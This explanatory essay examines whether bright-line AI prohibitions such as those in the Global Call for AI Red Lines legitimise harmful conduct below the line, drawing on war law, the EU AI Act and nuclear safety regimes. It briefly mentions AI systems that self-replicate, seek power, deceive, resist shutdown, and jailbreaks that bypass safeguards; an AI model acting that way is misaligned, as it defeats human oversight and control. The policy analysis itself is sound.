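# How bright-line AI prohibitions can make everything short of the line look acceptable

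## What AI red lines are and what the objection to them says

An AI red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence, whatever the benefits. Most rules on technology are based on weighing benefits against harms. A medicines regulator, for example, licenses a drug with serious side effects because it helps more people than it harms, and withdraws the licence if that changes. But if a red line forbids leaving the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system, no gain in speed or accuracy can justify an exception.

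In recent years scientists, campaigners and UN officials have pressed governments to agree on a short list of bright-line AI prohibitions. Critics fear that no one will do more than the list requires. Everything left off the list, harmful or not, would then come to look acceptable simply because nobody had forbidden it.

### Uses, behaviours and thresholds

In *Extreme risks from AI*, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the association of national parliaments, refers to "categorical prohibitions" on what people may build an AI system to do or use it to do. A red line on a use restricts whoever deploys or operates a system, while a red line on a behaviour restricts whoever designs it. Surveillance can fall under either, as in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website. A law against the use would let a city own software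 that can follow every face in a public square, but not use it for that. If the law instead prohibited the behaviour, the developer would have to build a system that will not do this at all, even on request. If a householder told an AI agent to guard the house, for example, the agent would have to refuse to track the neighbours.

A behavioural line would require a developer to show before release that the system will not cross it, whereas courts can punish a forbidden use after it happens. The operator of a nuclear plant similarly has to show a very low chance of failure before starting the reactor. *AI governance through global red lines* considers whether developers of today's large language models could meet such a requirement and concludes that "probably they cannot".

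Red lines are easily confused with thresholds, which often appear next to them. A threshold is a measured level of capability, computing power or risk at which a rule starts to apply. Above some thresholds developers must stop, while above others they must register, test or report. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere asked for both prohibitions and duties in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the product of a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without humans' express approval and help. They also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Developers could continue above those levels, but under government oversight.

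At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, leading companies promised to name thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A developer that crosses such a threshold may continue once its safeguards are good enough. The threshold is therefore not a red line under the strict definition, though campaigners count it as a step towards one.

The dispute depends on the difference between a floor and a ceiling. A floor is the least protection a rule requires, which actors may exceed. A ceiling is the most protection that actors provide in practice, or that anyone is allowed to require of them. Proponents intend red lines as a floor, and *AI governance through global red lines* describes them as a "minimum baseline". But a floor also becomes a ceiling if every company does only the minimum. Whether that happens usually depends on what people do after the rule takes effect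 rather than on its wording, unless a legislature bars regulators from requiring more.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, managed by two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It now has more than 300, along with the support of more than 90 organisations. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and eleven former heads of state and ministers. Some senior people at the companies that any red line would bind also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

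The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make sure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They do not say which lines. The organisers offer examples but say the campaign endorses none in particular, since scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions together.

Six of the examples concern uses:

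- AI control over nuclear launch decisions
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- systems that pass for human without disclosing that they are AI
- child sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of minors
- superhuman persuasion aimed at large populations

Four more red lines cover behaviours: offensive cyber capabilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication or major self-improvement without human authorisation, and systems that nobody can shut down immediately once people lose control of them. The sorting is loose, since the organisers list the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents" as a behaviour even though releasing a system is a company's action.

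They argue that any such list should be short because red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", including rival states. They mean this as a strength, but a critic who worries that the agreed minimum will become the most that states do could quote the same phrase.

The deadline is also less demanding than the Global Call's wording suggests. Read literally, the Call asks for a finished agreement, with enforcement, within about fifteen months. In their answers to common questions, its organisers describe a more modest goal for the end of 2026: either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by ministers of willing states that launches the negotiations. The treaty itself, with its list of prohibitions, means of verification and independent oversight body, would come later.

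### How far governments had got by December 2026

None of the main texts that governments issued between July and late November 2026 met even the modest version. The organisers said they had engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months, and that the same six areas of risk came up at every one. They had hoped that the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance would end its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with a document setting out clear and verifiable red lines.

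All 193 UN member states had a seat at the Dialogue in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an agenda that included AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety and human oversight. It mentions a renewed appeal by UN Secretary-General António Guterres for controls on autonomous weapons, but no agreed prohibitions. The chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI presented its first report there and deliberately made no policy recommendations. Two weeks later, Tanner and colleagues brought together experts, some of whom thought the discussion had stayed abstract. The Dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027, five months after the campaign's deadline.

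In September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). Two weeks later, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with 22 signatories. They wanted mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and perhaps an international institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Unlike red lines, these thresholds would trigger a meeting without prohibiting anything. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

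The United States' absence was deliberate. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. On 23 September, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) discusses this alongside a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. On 24 September, the Call's two organisers and AI Safety Connect issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI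 systems do the work of building better AI systems.

In November, the leaders of nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating models and better reporting of incidents, and the developers promised mechanisms for shutting their models down. But they again named nothing that a developer may never build. CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

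On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy had already said that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, Head Topics reported in *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The Berliner Zeitung, in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, described the closing declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

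Governments were discussing a prohibition only on lethal autonomous weapons. Those talks began before the Call, and they stalled. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book. The conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

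Some AI red lines already exist. UNESCO's member states called in 2021 for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance by AI, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the EU's AI Act bans certain practices. But global diplomacy in 2026 produced a good deal of soft language about testing and reporting and no new prohibitions, which is the reverse of what critics of red lines fear. Nobody can yet observe how a global treaty on AI red lines would affect conduct that falls short of them, so evidence has to come from places where people have lived with limits for longer.

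### Four claims inside one objection

The ceiling effect is the feared result, the claimed tendency of a prohibition to weaken restraint below the line. The worry contains four claims that are easier to judge separately, though it is usually raised as one. The campaign's example about persuasion is a ban on manipulating large populations at once by deploying systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts. A companion chatbot that talks lonely customers into spending more, one at a time and with roughly the skill of a good salesman, would fall below that line.

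One legal claim is that people will assume whatever a prohibition doesn't cover is permitted. When a regulator questions the chatbot, its maker can reply that governments considered manipulation by AI and chose where to draw the line, and that this product is lawful. Without the line, the company could only have said that nobody had decided. The drafting method in *AI governance through global red lines* lends some support to this reading. It starts from two boundaries, one where a behaviour is definitely unacceptable and one where it is "definitely acceptable", and then narrows the grey area between them. Presumably the second means acceptable only as far as that one red line is concerned, but the phrase does not include that limit.

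Critics also make a separate claim about conduct, which they expect to drift up to the line. In their account, the maker of a milder chatbot sees competitors going as far as the limit allows and builds something pushier. This drift is hard to establish from where actors end up. Economists use the term "bunching" for a cluster of actors just on the permitted side of a limit, but some of those actors may have come down from above the limit, in which case the rule worked for them.

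The objection also applies to what companies tell the public. A developer might test a chatbot, find it no more persuasive than a human expert, and present the result as proof that the product is safe. Even a flawless test would establish only that the system did not cross one particular line, but customers would take it to mean that the system is harmless. Behavioural red lines would regularly produce such results, because developers would have to demonstrate compliance before every release.

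The objection's last claim is that red lines narrow what people pay attention to and feel responsible for. Regulators and safety teams have limited time, and if the prohibited cases take up most of it, fewer people look at the companion chatbot. An engineer who might once have asked whether a product was decent instead asks whether it is on the prohibited list, and leaves the rest to the compliance department.

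Each of these claims can be true without the others. The drafters of a treaty could state that it authorises nothing, and companies might still operate as close to the line as they can for commercial reasons. Or companies might stay well clear of the line and misleadingly advertise that as a guarantee. A safety team could lose interest in anything not on the list even if no lawyer or press officer did anything wrong. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A court's ruling on how to interpret a treaty's silence is little help in understanding how engineers behave, and data on factories that cluster just under a pollution limit can't establish what a passed AI test proves.

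Critics must also show that a red line makes people less restrained than they would be without it. Harm below the line isn't enough to show this, since there would be harm without a red line too. The common complaint that governments will never enforce red lines is separate, because all four claims concern people who obey them.

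## Why critics think a prohibition can license what it leaves out

Lawyers made this objection about war decades before anyone made it about AI. The laws of war prohibit certain weapons and targets but leave a great deal of killing lawful. Nardin (1974), in *The Laws of War and Moral Judgment*, accepted that societies should regulate anything as ugly as warfare, but he was troubled that armies could obey the rules and still cause so much destruction. He thought the rules "appear to condone violence" by belligerents with indefensible aims.

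Twenty years later, Jochnick and Normand (1994), in *The Legitimation of Violence*, went further and argued that the laws had made war worse. Their example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition fought Iraq for 43 days. The war was reputed to be one of the cleanest and most lawful in history. Coalition leaders encouraged this view by citing international law, both to condemn Iraq's conduct and to praise their own side's restraint. Jochnick and Normand thought this was persuasive because people assume that a legal war is a humane one, although an army can comply with "a set of technical guidelines" and still cause enormous suffering. They said most independent studies put civilian deaths at over 100,000. They concluded that the laws of war "may have increased the destruction in Iraq" by making the bombing appear just.

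The "may" matters because a high death toll doesn't show that fewer people would have died without the law. The argument is also partly about who wrote the rules. Jochnick and Normand say that the laws of war were deliberately written to put military necessity ahead of humanitarian values, but they accept that better laws could impose effective limits. Their argument would be strongest against AI red lines that governments and companies had drafted to avoid restricting anything they already planned to do.

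Ecologists had a similar dispute in 2009, after a group of scientists proposed nine "planetary boundaries", limits on human pressure on the environment beyond which catastrophic change becomes likely. William Schlesinger, president of the Cary Institute of Ecosystem Studies, replied that changes in the planet's chemistry should alarm people "whether or not we cross a catastrophic threshold any time soon". Walsh, who quoted him in TIME, took this to mean that people can still harm the Earth if they focus too much on upper limits, though he also thought clearer limits would help climate negotiators.

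Schlesinger's remark is about damage that happens before anyone reaches the limit. Critics of thresholds often make the stronger claim that a threshold invites people to degrade the environment right up to it. That claim holds only if governments treat the distance to the limit as room they are free to use. The temperature limit that governments later adopted for the climate can be used to test whether they do.

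### Who says this about AI

Few people in the AI debate make the argument explicitly, and the clearest version comes from ARTICLE 19 (2024), an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression and supports red lines. In a guide for groups seeking bans on technologies such as facial recognition, it warned that a narrow demand "may imply that only certain forms of biometric technologies present risks", or that the risks arise only when certain people use them. Critics have faulted bans on police use of biometric technology, for instance, for leaving out border control.

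ARTICLE 19 reports that some groups avoid calling for bans because they expect governments to respond with permissive laws, especially governments that have already invested in the technology. Such laws can encourage its use and make it look legitimate. Campaigners' arguments can also backfire. Many criticize facial recognition for misidentifying people, but a more accurate system would seem to answer that complaint while making surveillance more effective. ARTICLE 19 regards these as pitfalls to plan around, and it still wants red lines.

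European digital-rights groups have come closest to saying that a prohibition made things worse. The EU's AI Act was the world's first law to draw red lines for AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They restrict live facial recognition in public spaces but make exceptions for the police. EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, argued in *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) that the Act could become "a blueprint" for the surveillance it was supposed to stop. No EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, so in EDRi's view the exceptions gave the practice a legitimacy it had lacked. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, added that under an earlier draft of the Act, authorities would have to install the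 infrastructure for biometric surveillance to use the exceptions at all.

This differs from the more common complaint that the Act has loopholes. Liberties, another civil-rights group, feared that gaps would turn the prohibitions into "empty declarations", and Amnesty International objected in its EU statement that European companies could still export systems that would be illegal at home. Empty declarations would leave surveillance roughly unchanged, whereas EDRi thinks the Act advanced it. But even EDRi objects to the exceptions rather than to prohibition as such. It wanted a full ban and welcomed the Act's acceptance that some AI systems have no place in a democratic society. A strict red line has no exceptions, so this criticism would not apply to it, although people could still argue about whatever lay outside its definition.

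The first draft of the Act prohibited certain manipulative AI systems, but only if they caused, or were likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out that manipulation would "appear permitted" as long as it was unlikely to harm an individual. One of the European Commission's examples of a prohibited system was an inaudible sound, tuned by AI, that keeps lorry drivers driving longer than is safe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought such examples bordered on the fantastical, and remarked that a cynic might suspect the Commission cared more about the prohibitions' "rhetorical value than practical effect".

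They also warned that the draft could prevent national governments from passing stricter laws. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Expert explainer* gives targeted marketing by private companies as an example of what countries might lose the power to legislate on. The University of Aberdeen raised the same concern about AI systems outside the high-risk category, for which the draft contained only "very light rules". This would put a ceiling on national regulation, but the ceiling would come from the Act's attempt to harmonise national laws, and a legislature could include a red line without harmonising them.

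The broadest version of the criticism is about thresholds rather than prohibitions. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, define a risk threshold as a level above which someone must act and "below which risks may be accepted". On this definition, accepting the risks below a threshold is part of its purpose. They object that AI companies now choose the thresholds themselves. The companies then describe their tests in the language of safety engineering, and officials may approve military systems that have only "a veneer of safety".

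The two support red lines, but they want societies to set the thresholds through democratic deliberation. The AI Now Institute, where both work, has published its own list of prohibitions. *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* would forbid emotion-detection systems and the use of AI to deny health insurance claims, among other things.

Other disputes over red lines have mostly been about different questions. Online critics of the Global Call have complained that its examples have no clear trigger, or that drawing lines nobody will enforce makes matters worse. At a workshop described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), participants from AI safety institutes and companies considered whether red lines were politically feasible, how to measure violations and how to define them clearly.

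In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic told the US Defense Department that it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. EFF's *Tech Companies Shouldn't Be Bullied Into Doing Surveillance* (2026) urged the company to stand firm, and IHRB's *Anthropic’s line in the sand* praised it for insisting on a debate. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, asked what the company meant by mass surveillance and advised it to refine its lines.

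A critic could still use this case to support the argument. Scientific American quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company will support national defence "in all ways except" those that would make the United States more like its autocratic adversaries. Read literally, this endorses everything outside the exceptions. According to EFF, the controversy began when Anthropic began to suspect that its AI had played a part in the American attack on Venezuela on 3 January. Neither of the company's red lines would cover an attack that people plan and carry out themselves with an AI system's help.

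That reading is an inference, as is most of the case that AI red lines can license what they leave out. The case extends arguments about war and ecology to AI, with some direct support from people who have fought over facial recognition.

### Why a line might weaken restraint

Critics seldom explain in detail why a prohibition would make anyone behave worse. One explanation is that people can deflect blame by pointing to their compliance, as the companion chatbot maker did when it replied that its product is lawful. If this defence usually works, harmful conduct below the line damages reputations less than it used to, and people have less reason to avoid it. This can happen even if the drafters didn't intend it, as long as the audience treats "lawful" and "decent" as the same thing. Jochnick and Normand found that assumption behind the Gulf War's good reputation.

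American surveillance law provides an example of such a defence. Government agencies may legally acquire huge amounts of data on people's movements, web browsing and finances, and use AI to analyse it, according to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). The result may amount to mass surveillance, but an official accused of it could truthfully say that every step was lawful. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, which would have removed this defence by closing a gap left by existing law, but the Pentagon refused. A prohibition can therefore remove a defence from people who cross the line as well as give one to people who stay short of it, though critics tend to mention only the second effect.

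A published number may also become a reference point. *How useful are “planetary boundaries”?* (2009), a post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, describes how this can begin. The scientists who proposed the boundaries needed a limit for species loss, and as "a very preliminary estimate" they chose ten times the natural rate of extinction. The post calls this "a complete shot in the dark" that the scientists then presented as a firm limit. Readers could easily adopt the number without its uncertainty. An AI developer might do the same with a risk threshold. Suppose its engineers have kept risk as low as they can, without a target figure. If a regulator then publishes a threshold three times higher than the risk they achieved, their extra caution might look like waste, and a manager might ask what the company gets from it.

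A regulator can try to keep companies from clustering at a limit by also publishing a stricter target. Khlaaf and Myers West recall that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of ordinary life, and a far lower figure as the target for designers. Data on regulated industries would be needed to show whether companies really do cluster at limits. The mechanism is also weaker for red lines that contain no number. An AI system either has the authority to launch nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and it is hard to see how anyone could go right up to that line without crossing it, except perhaps by keeping a human in charge who approves whatever the system recommends.

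Finally, a red line can divert political effort from the problems it leaves out. Before it can take effect, negotiators have to define what is forbidden, persuade rival states to accept the definition and work out how to verify compliance, which leaves them less time for anything else. In 2012 the scientist Simon Lewis criticised planetary boundaries for diverting political attention from other urgent problems. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Reply in Nature* (2012), four researchers replied that it was a mistake to see boundaries as "a call for multilateral negotiations around static limits", and that they had in mind a more flexible system operating at several levels. The organisers of the Global Call can't use this reply so easily, because they are asking for multilateral negotiations.

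The harm may continue after the negotiations. A proposal in Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, would start AI regulation with a "negative list" of no-go zones. If governments pass that list first and plan to deal with everything else later, voters may already consider the problem solved by the time ministers return to the rest. Campaigners can also lose influence. One person interviewed by ARTICLE 19 said that where a state is determined to use a technology, demanding a ban can be "the end of the conversation". Officials then write the rules without the people who wanted them to be strict. Something similar might happen inside companies if rules weaken employees' own sense of responsibility, a possibility that psychologists and economists have studied in experiments.

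Many companies in Europe opposed red lines, which is awkward for critics, because companies should welcome red lines if they are an easy way to win approval for everything else. Members of the expert group that advised the Commission on AI said that industry pressure had led the group to drop the term "red lines" from its recommendations, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount. EDRi also recalls strong industry opposition to the idea that the law should ban any AI at all. This doesn't refute the critics, since a company might fight a prohibition and then advertise its compliance. But it suggests that the companies expected the bans to hurt them more than such advertising would help.

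### Five developers and one line

Even if all of these mechanisms are real, a red line can do more good than harm. Suppose five developers run risks of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 on some agreed scale, and a government caps risk at some level between 5 and 8. The two riskiest developers have to reduce their risk. If critics are right, the three careful ones may also increase theirs.

The table shows the results with the line at 6 and at 7. The column of sums is the right measure if harm rises in proportion to risk. The last column adds up the squares of the risks, which is appropriate if a developer that doubles its risk does four times the harm.

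| | Risks | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line | 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 | 30 | 246 |
| Line at 6, careful developers stay put | 2, 3, 5, 6, 6 | 22 | 110 |
| Line at 6, everyone moves to the line | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 180 |
| Line at 7, careful developers stay put | 2, 3, 5, 7, 7 | 24 | 136 |
| Line at 7, everyone moves to the line | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 35 | 245 |

With the line at 6, total risk can't rise above where it started, however far the careful developers drift, because 6 was the average of the five original risks. If they all drifted up to the line, though, that would eliminate the benefit and change who bears the risk. Customers of the most careful developer would face three times as much risk as before, while customers of the most reckless would face half as much.

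If the line is set at 7, the rule can increase total risk, as critics fear. The three careful developers can together add eleven units of risk without crossing the line. If they add more than six, total risk is higher than it was without any rule, and if they add all eleven, it reaches 35.

Squaring the numbers changes the result. Even with all five developers at 7, the sum is 245, slightly below the original 246, because bringing the most dangerous developer down from 12 reduces it so much. If harm instead rises more slowly than risk, the first few units of risk do most of the damage, and even the line at 6 would leave people worse off once every developer had moved up to it.

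The net effect of a red line therefore depends on where it is drawn, how far careful developers drift up towards it, and whether harm rises faster than risk. Many of the Global Call's examples, such as nuclear launch and weapons of mass destruction, involve catastrophes, where harm plausibly rises very steeply. This favours a prohibition even if it causes considerable drift. The critics' best examples are surveillance and manipulation, where many modest intrusions might matter more than one extreme case.

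The example also assumes that the same five developers would have stayed where they were without a rule. Clear permission might attract newcomers. If all five had drifted to a line at 6, a sixth developer there would raise the total from 30 to 36. EDRi has this kind of worry about police forces, which might start using facial recognition after previously avoiding it. But competition might have been pushing the careful developers upwards anyway. If all five would otherwise have ended up at 10, a line at 7 reduces the total from 50 to 35 even if everyone moves right up to it. An observer who arrived afterwards would still see five developers at the line, as critics predicted.

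## Why proponents place red lines on top of wider risk management

The three careful developers in the last example could drift up to the line because it was the only rule they faced. Proponents generally want other rules too. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* calls red lines "not a complete solution for all AI risks". The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, co-written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes them as a starting point, not a full list of bad behaviour. If a second rule required every developer to keep reducing its risk, a developer already at 2 couldn't defend a move to 7 by saying that 7 was legal.

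Placing red lines on top of wider risk management is the proponents' best answer to the ceiling effect. But if that answer depends so heavily on the wider duties, it isn't obvious why anyone would campaign for the prohibitions first.

### Why they start with prohibitions

Regulators often learn from accidents. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, notes that the United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam two years earlier. A country can survive learning about dams this way, but if people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, there might be nobody left who could apply the lesson. *AI governance through global red lines* therefore argues that fines, liability and criminal penalties can't deter this kind of failure, and that the rule has to work before the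 harm happens.

Irreversibility explains only some of the campaign's examples. A chatbot that poses as a human can do serious damage, but a court can order the company to stop and compensate its victims. Similarly, a government can abolish social scoring. For these examples, proponents need to argue instead that some uses of AI are too unethical to permit even if society could recover from them.

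Prohibitions may also be easier for rivals to agree on. The United States and China would have to agree on what AI's benefits are worth to regulate it by weighing benefits against harms, but they need to agree on much less to decide that neither wants an AI system launching nuclear weapons. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* call red lines the lowest common denominator among states and note that governments negotiated treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War. Senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the IDAIS scientists presented their 2024 consensus statement to them, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

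Enthusiasm for red lines doesn't commit anyone to them, and people can agree on a phrase more easily than on its definition. *AI governance through global red lines* gives power-seeking as an example. A definition would have to distinguish a bid for control from an AI system's request for more computing power just to finish a harmless task sooner. Self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions.

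A shared minimum would help companies too. A developer that holds back alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that binds both removes that disadvantage for the conduct it prohibits, but competition could still weaken standards for everything else.

Finally, a prohibition gives people a clear point at which to refuse. An engineer who objects that a project's harms outweigh its benefits can lose the argument to a manager who weighs them differently, but a project on a prohibited list is ruled out without any weighing. The campaign's organisers cite Anthropic's refusal to drop its two red lines from a $200 million Pentagon contract. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. Other companies can adopt two short prohibitions much more easily than a long risk assessment of one company's products.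 However, the red lines helped people who already wanted to refuse, and Anthropic had set them itself.

*AI governance through global red lines* predicts that an agreement on prohibitions will lay the groundwork for common standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. Because the prohibitions come first, proponents face the worry that governments will adopt them and never put the other measures in place.

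### How proof in advance could raise standards

Some proponents also argue that a red line on a behaviour would improve systems in other ways, because a developer that can't prove compliance before release would have to redesign the system.

Testing a sample of ordinary conversations wouldn't be enough, because people search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round an AI system's safeguards. A failure that is very rare among ordinary users may happen every time for an attacker who has found the right wording. To rule it out, a developer would need to understand why the system behaves as it does. According to the World Economic Forum article, this demand should lead to better safety engineering and more predictable systems. A developer with that understanding could presumably also prevent harmful behaviour that no one had prohibited.

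Nuclear power shows how this might work. According to Behrens and Özcan, American regulators require operators to show that each reactor's yearly risk of failure is below 1 in 10,000, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. Faulty pumps, power cuts and tired staff can contribute to a reactor failure, so an operator has to examine most of the plant to support such a figure. A limit on one outcome raises standards throughout the plant because so many ordinary faults can lead to that outcome.

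Developers of large language models are a long way from this. They often can't trace why a model gave a particular answer. They also train models to imitate what people write, and people do many of the things a red line would forbid. *AI governance through global red lines* says that if developers could predict a model's behaviour well, they would probably find that it does cross the line. It still argues that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, whatever developers can currently manage. Applied strictly, this standard would keep many of today's models off the market. That would also reduce the harm they do below the line, but without improving the models, and governments would face heavy pressure to accept weaker proof.

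China may already accept weaker proof. The same article mentions that Chinese providers of generative AI must demonstrate that their models won't produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. Chinese companies still release large language models, so the authorities presumably accept less than the high-confidence proof that, according to the article, developers probably can't give.

A company can meet a rule about a model's outputs without changing the model, by adding a filter, a separate program that reads each answer and blocks the forbidden ones. A chatbot with an excellent filter that blocks advice on biological weapons might flatter, manipulate or discriminate as much as before, and its developer would have learned almost nothing about why.

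The World Economic Forum article anticipates this problem. It says that a red line will advance safety engineering only if compliance is difficult and goes "well beyond simple output filters", and it calls for monitoring of the whole system, rigorous testing and enforceable accountability. It also suggests that regulators might require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These additions are sensible, but they imply that the prohibition doesn't raise standards by itself and that much depends on what evidence the regulator accepts.

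Whether a red line leads to research that helps with other risks also depends on the behaviour it prohibits. A developer might stop a system from copying itself by locking down the computers it runs on, without understanding the model any better. Deception is harder to prevent from outside the model, because a deceptive answer can look just like an honest one. A red line on deception would therefore be more likely to push developers to do this research, but it would also be harder to define and test.

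Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, offer a partial way to close the loophole. They want some thresholds to apply to what the model can do without safeguards, because in early 2025 users could easily bypass or remove nearly all safeguards. Adding a filter would then not help a developer comply. A developer might still comply by removing one dangerous subject from the training data, which, like a filter, would leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. The two articles that argue red lines bring wider benefits rely on comparisons with nuclear power and aviation, and neither cites an AI developer whose work to satisfy one prohibition improved anything else.

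### Limits with a duty underneath

Proponents have a stronger model in radiation protection, where a limit and a continuing duty have existed together for decades. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) bases its system on three principles:

- Justification: a decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm.
- Optimisation: operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
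- Dose limits: no individual should receive more than a fixed total from regulated sources.

The commission limits workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year, and members of the public to 1 millisievert a year. Suppose workers at a nuclear plant receive 8 millisieverts a year, and a new shield would reduce this to 3. They are already well below the limit, but the plant should still install the shield if the cost is reasonable. If the work served no useful purpose, the plant shouldn't expose them to any radiation.

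Nearly all countries have put the ICRP's 1990 dose limits into national law, according to a draft by the commission. Optimisation has been a fundamental principle since the 1970s, and when the ICRP (2007) revised its recommendations, it kept the limits and reinforced the duty to optimise. In this field, at least, a widely adopted limit did not lead rule-makers to drop the duty to optimise doses below it. This doesn't show how well operators carry out that duty, and the ICRP says success depends strongly on the quality of the dialogue between operator and regulator.

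Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses a similar scheme. It defined three regions of risk for nuclear power stations in 1992, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* recounts, and later applied them more widely. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gave these boundaries for risks of death:

| Region | One person's risk of death per year | What the operator has to do |
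|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Take any further measures that are reasonably practicable |

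HSE treats the figures as guidelines, and the exception at the top means its limit isn't strictly a red line. But the scheme deals directly with the critics' worry. HSE describes some risks as acceptable, though only at a level a thousand times lower than the limit for workers, and it attaches a duty to every risk in between.

The duty takes costs into account but favours safety, because an operator can reject a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It goes back to *Edwards v The National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine operator should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. According to HSE, the Court of Appeal held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to eliminate it.

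HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years of life left and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. The explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340 others, 40 of them permanently. Even a worker who was certain to die if the plant exploded would face a yearly risk only a hundredth of the limit for workers.

HSE valued preventing one death at £1,336,800 in 2003. Multiplying that by 20 deaths, by the yearly chance of an explosion and by 25 years gives £6,684. Adding injuries, valued in the same way, brings the total expected benefit of eliminating the risk to £9,283. Simply balancing costs against benefits would justify spending no more than that. But HSE says that, for an accident this serious, it might be reasonable to spend about ten times as much, or £93,000. If a £50,000 safety system would eliminate the risk, the company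 might well have to install it, although it costs more than five times its expected benefit. The company has to make this calculation even though the risk is under the limit.

HSE sometimes acts on even smaller risks. In the late 1990s, the public's yearly risk of dying from the use of gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable boundary. This average across the whole population understated the danger to tenants, some of whom died because their landlords had avoided paying for simple safety checks. HSE responded with firm enforcement and a publicity campaign.

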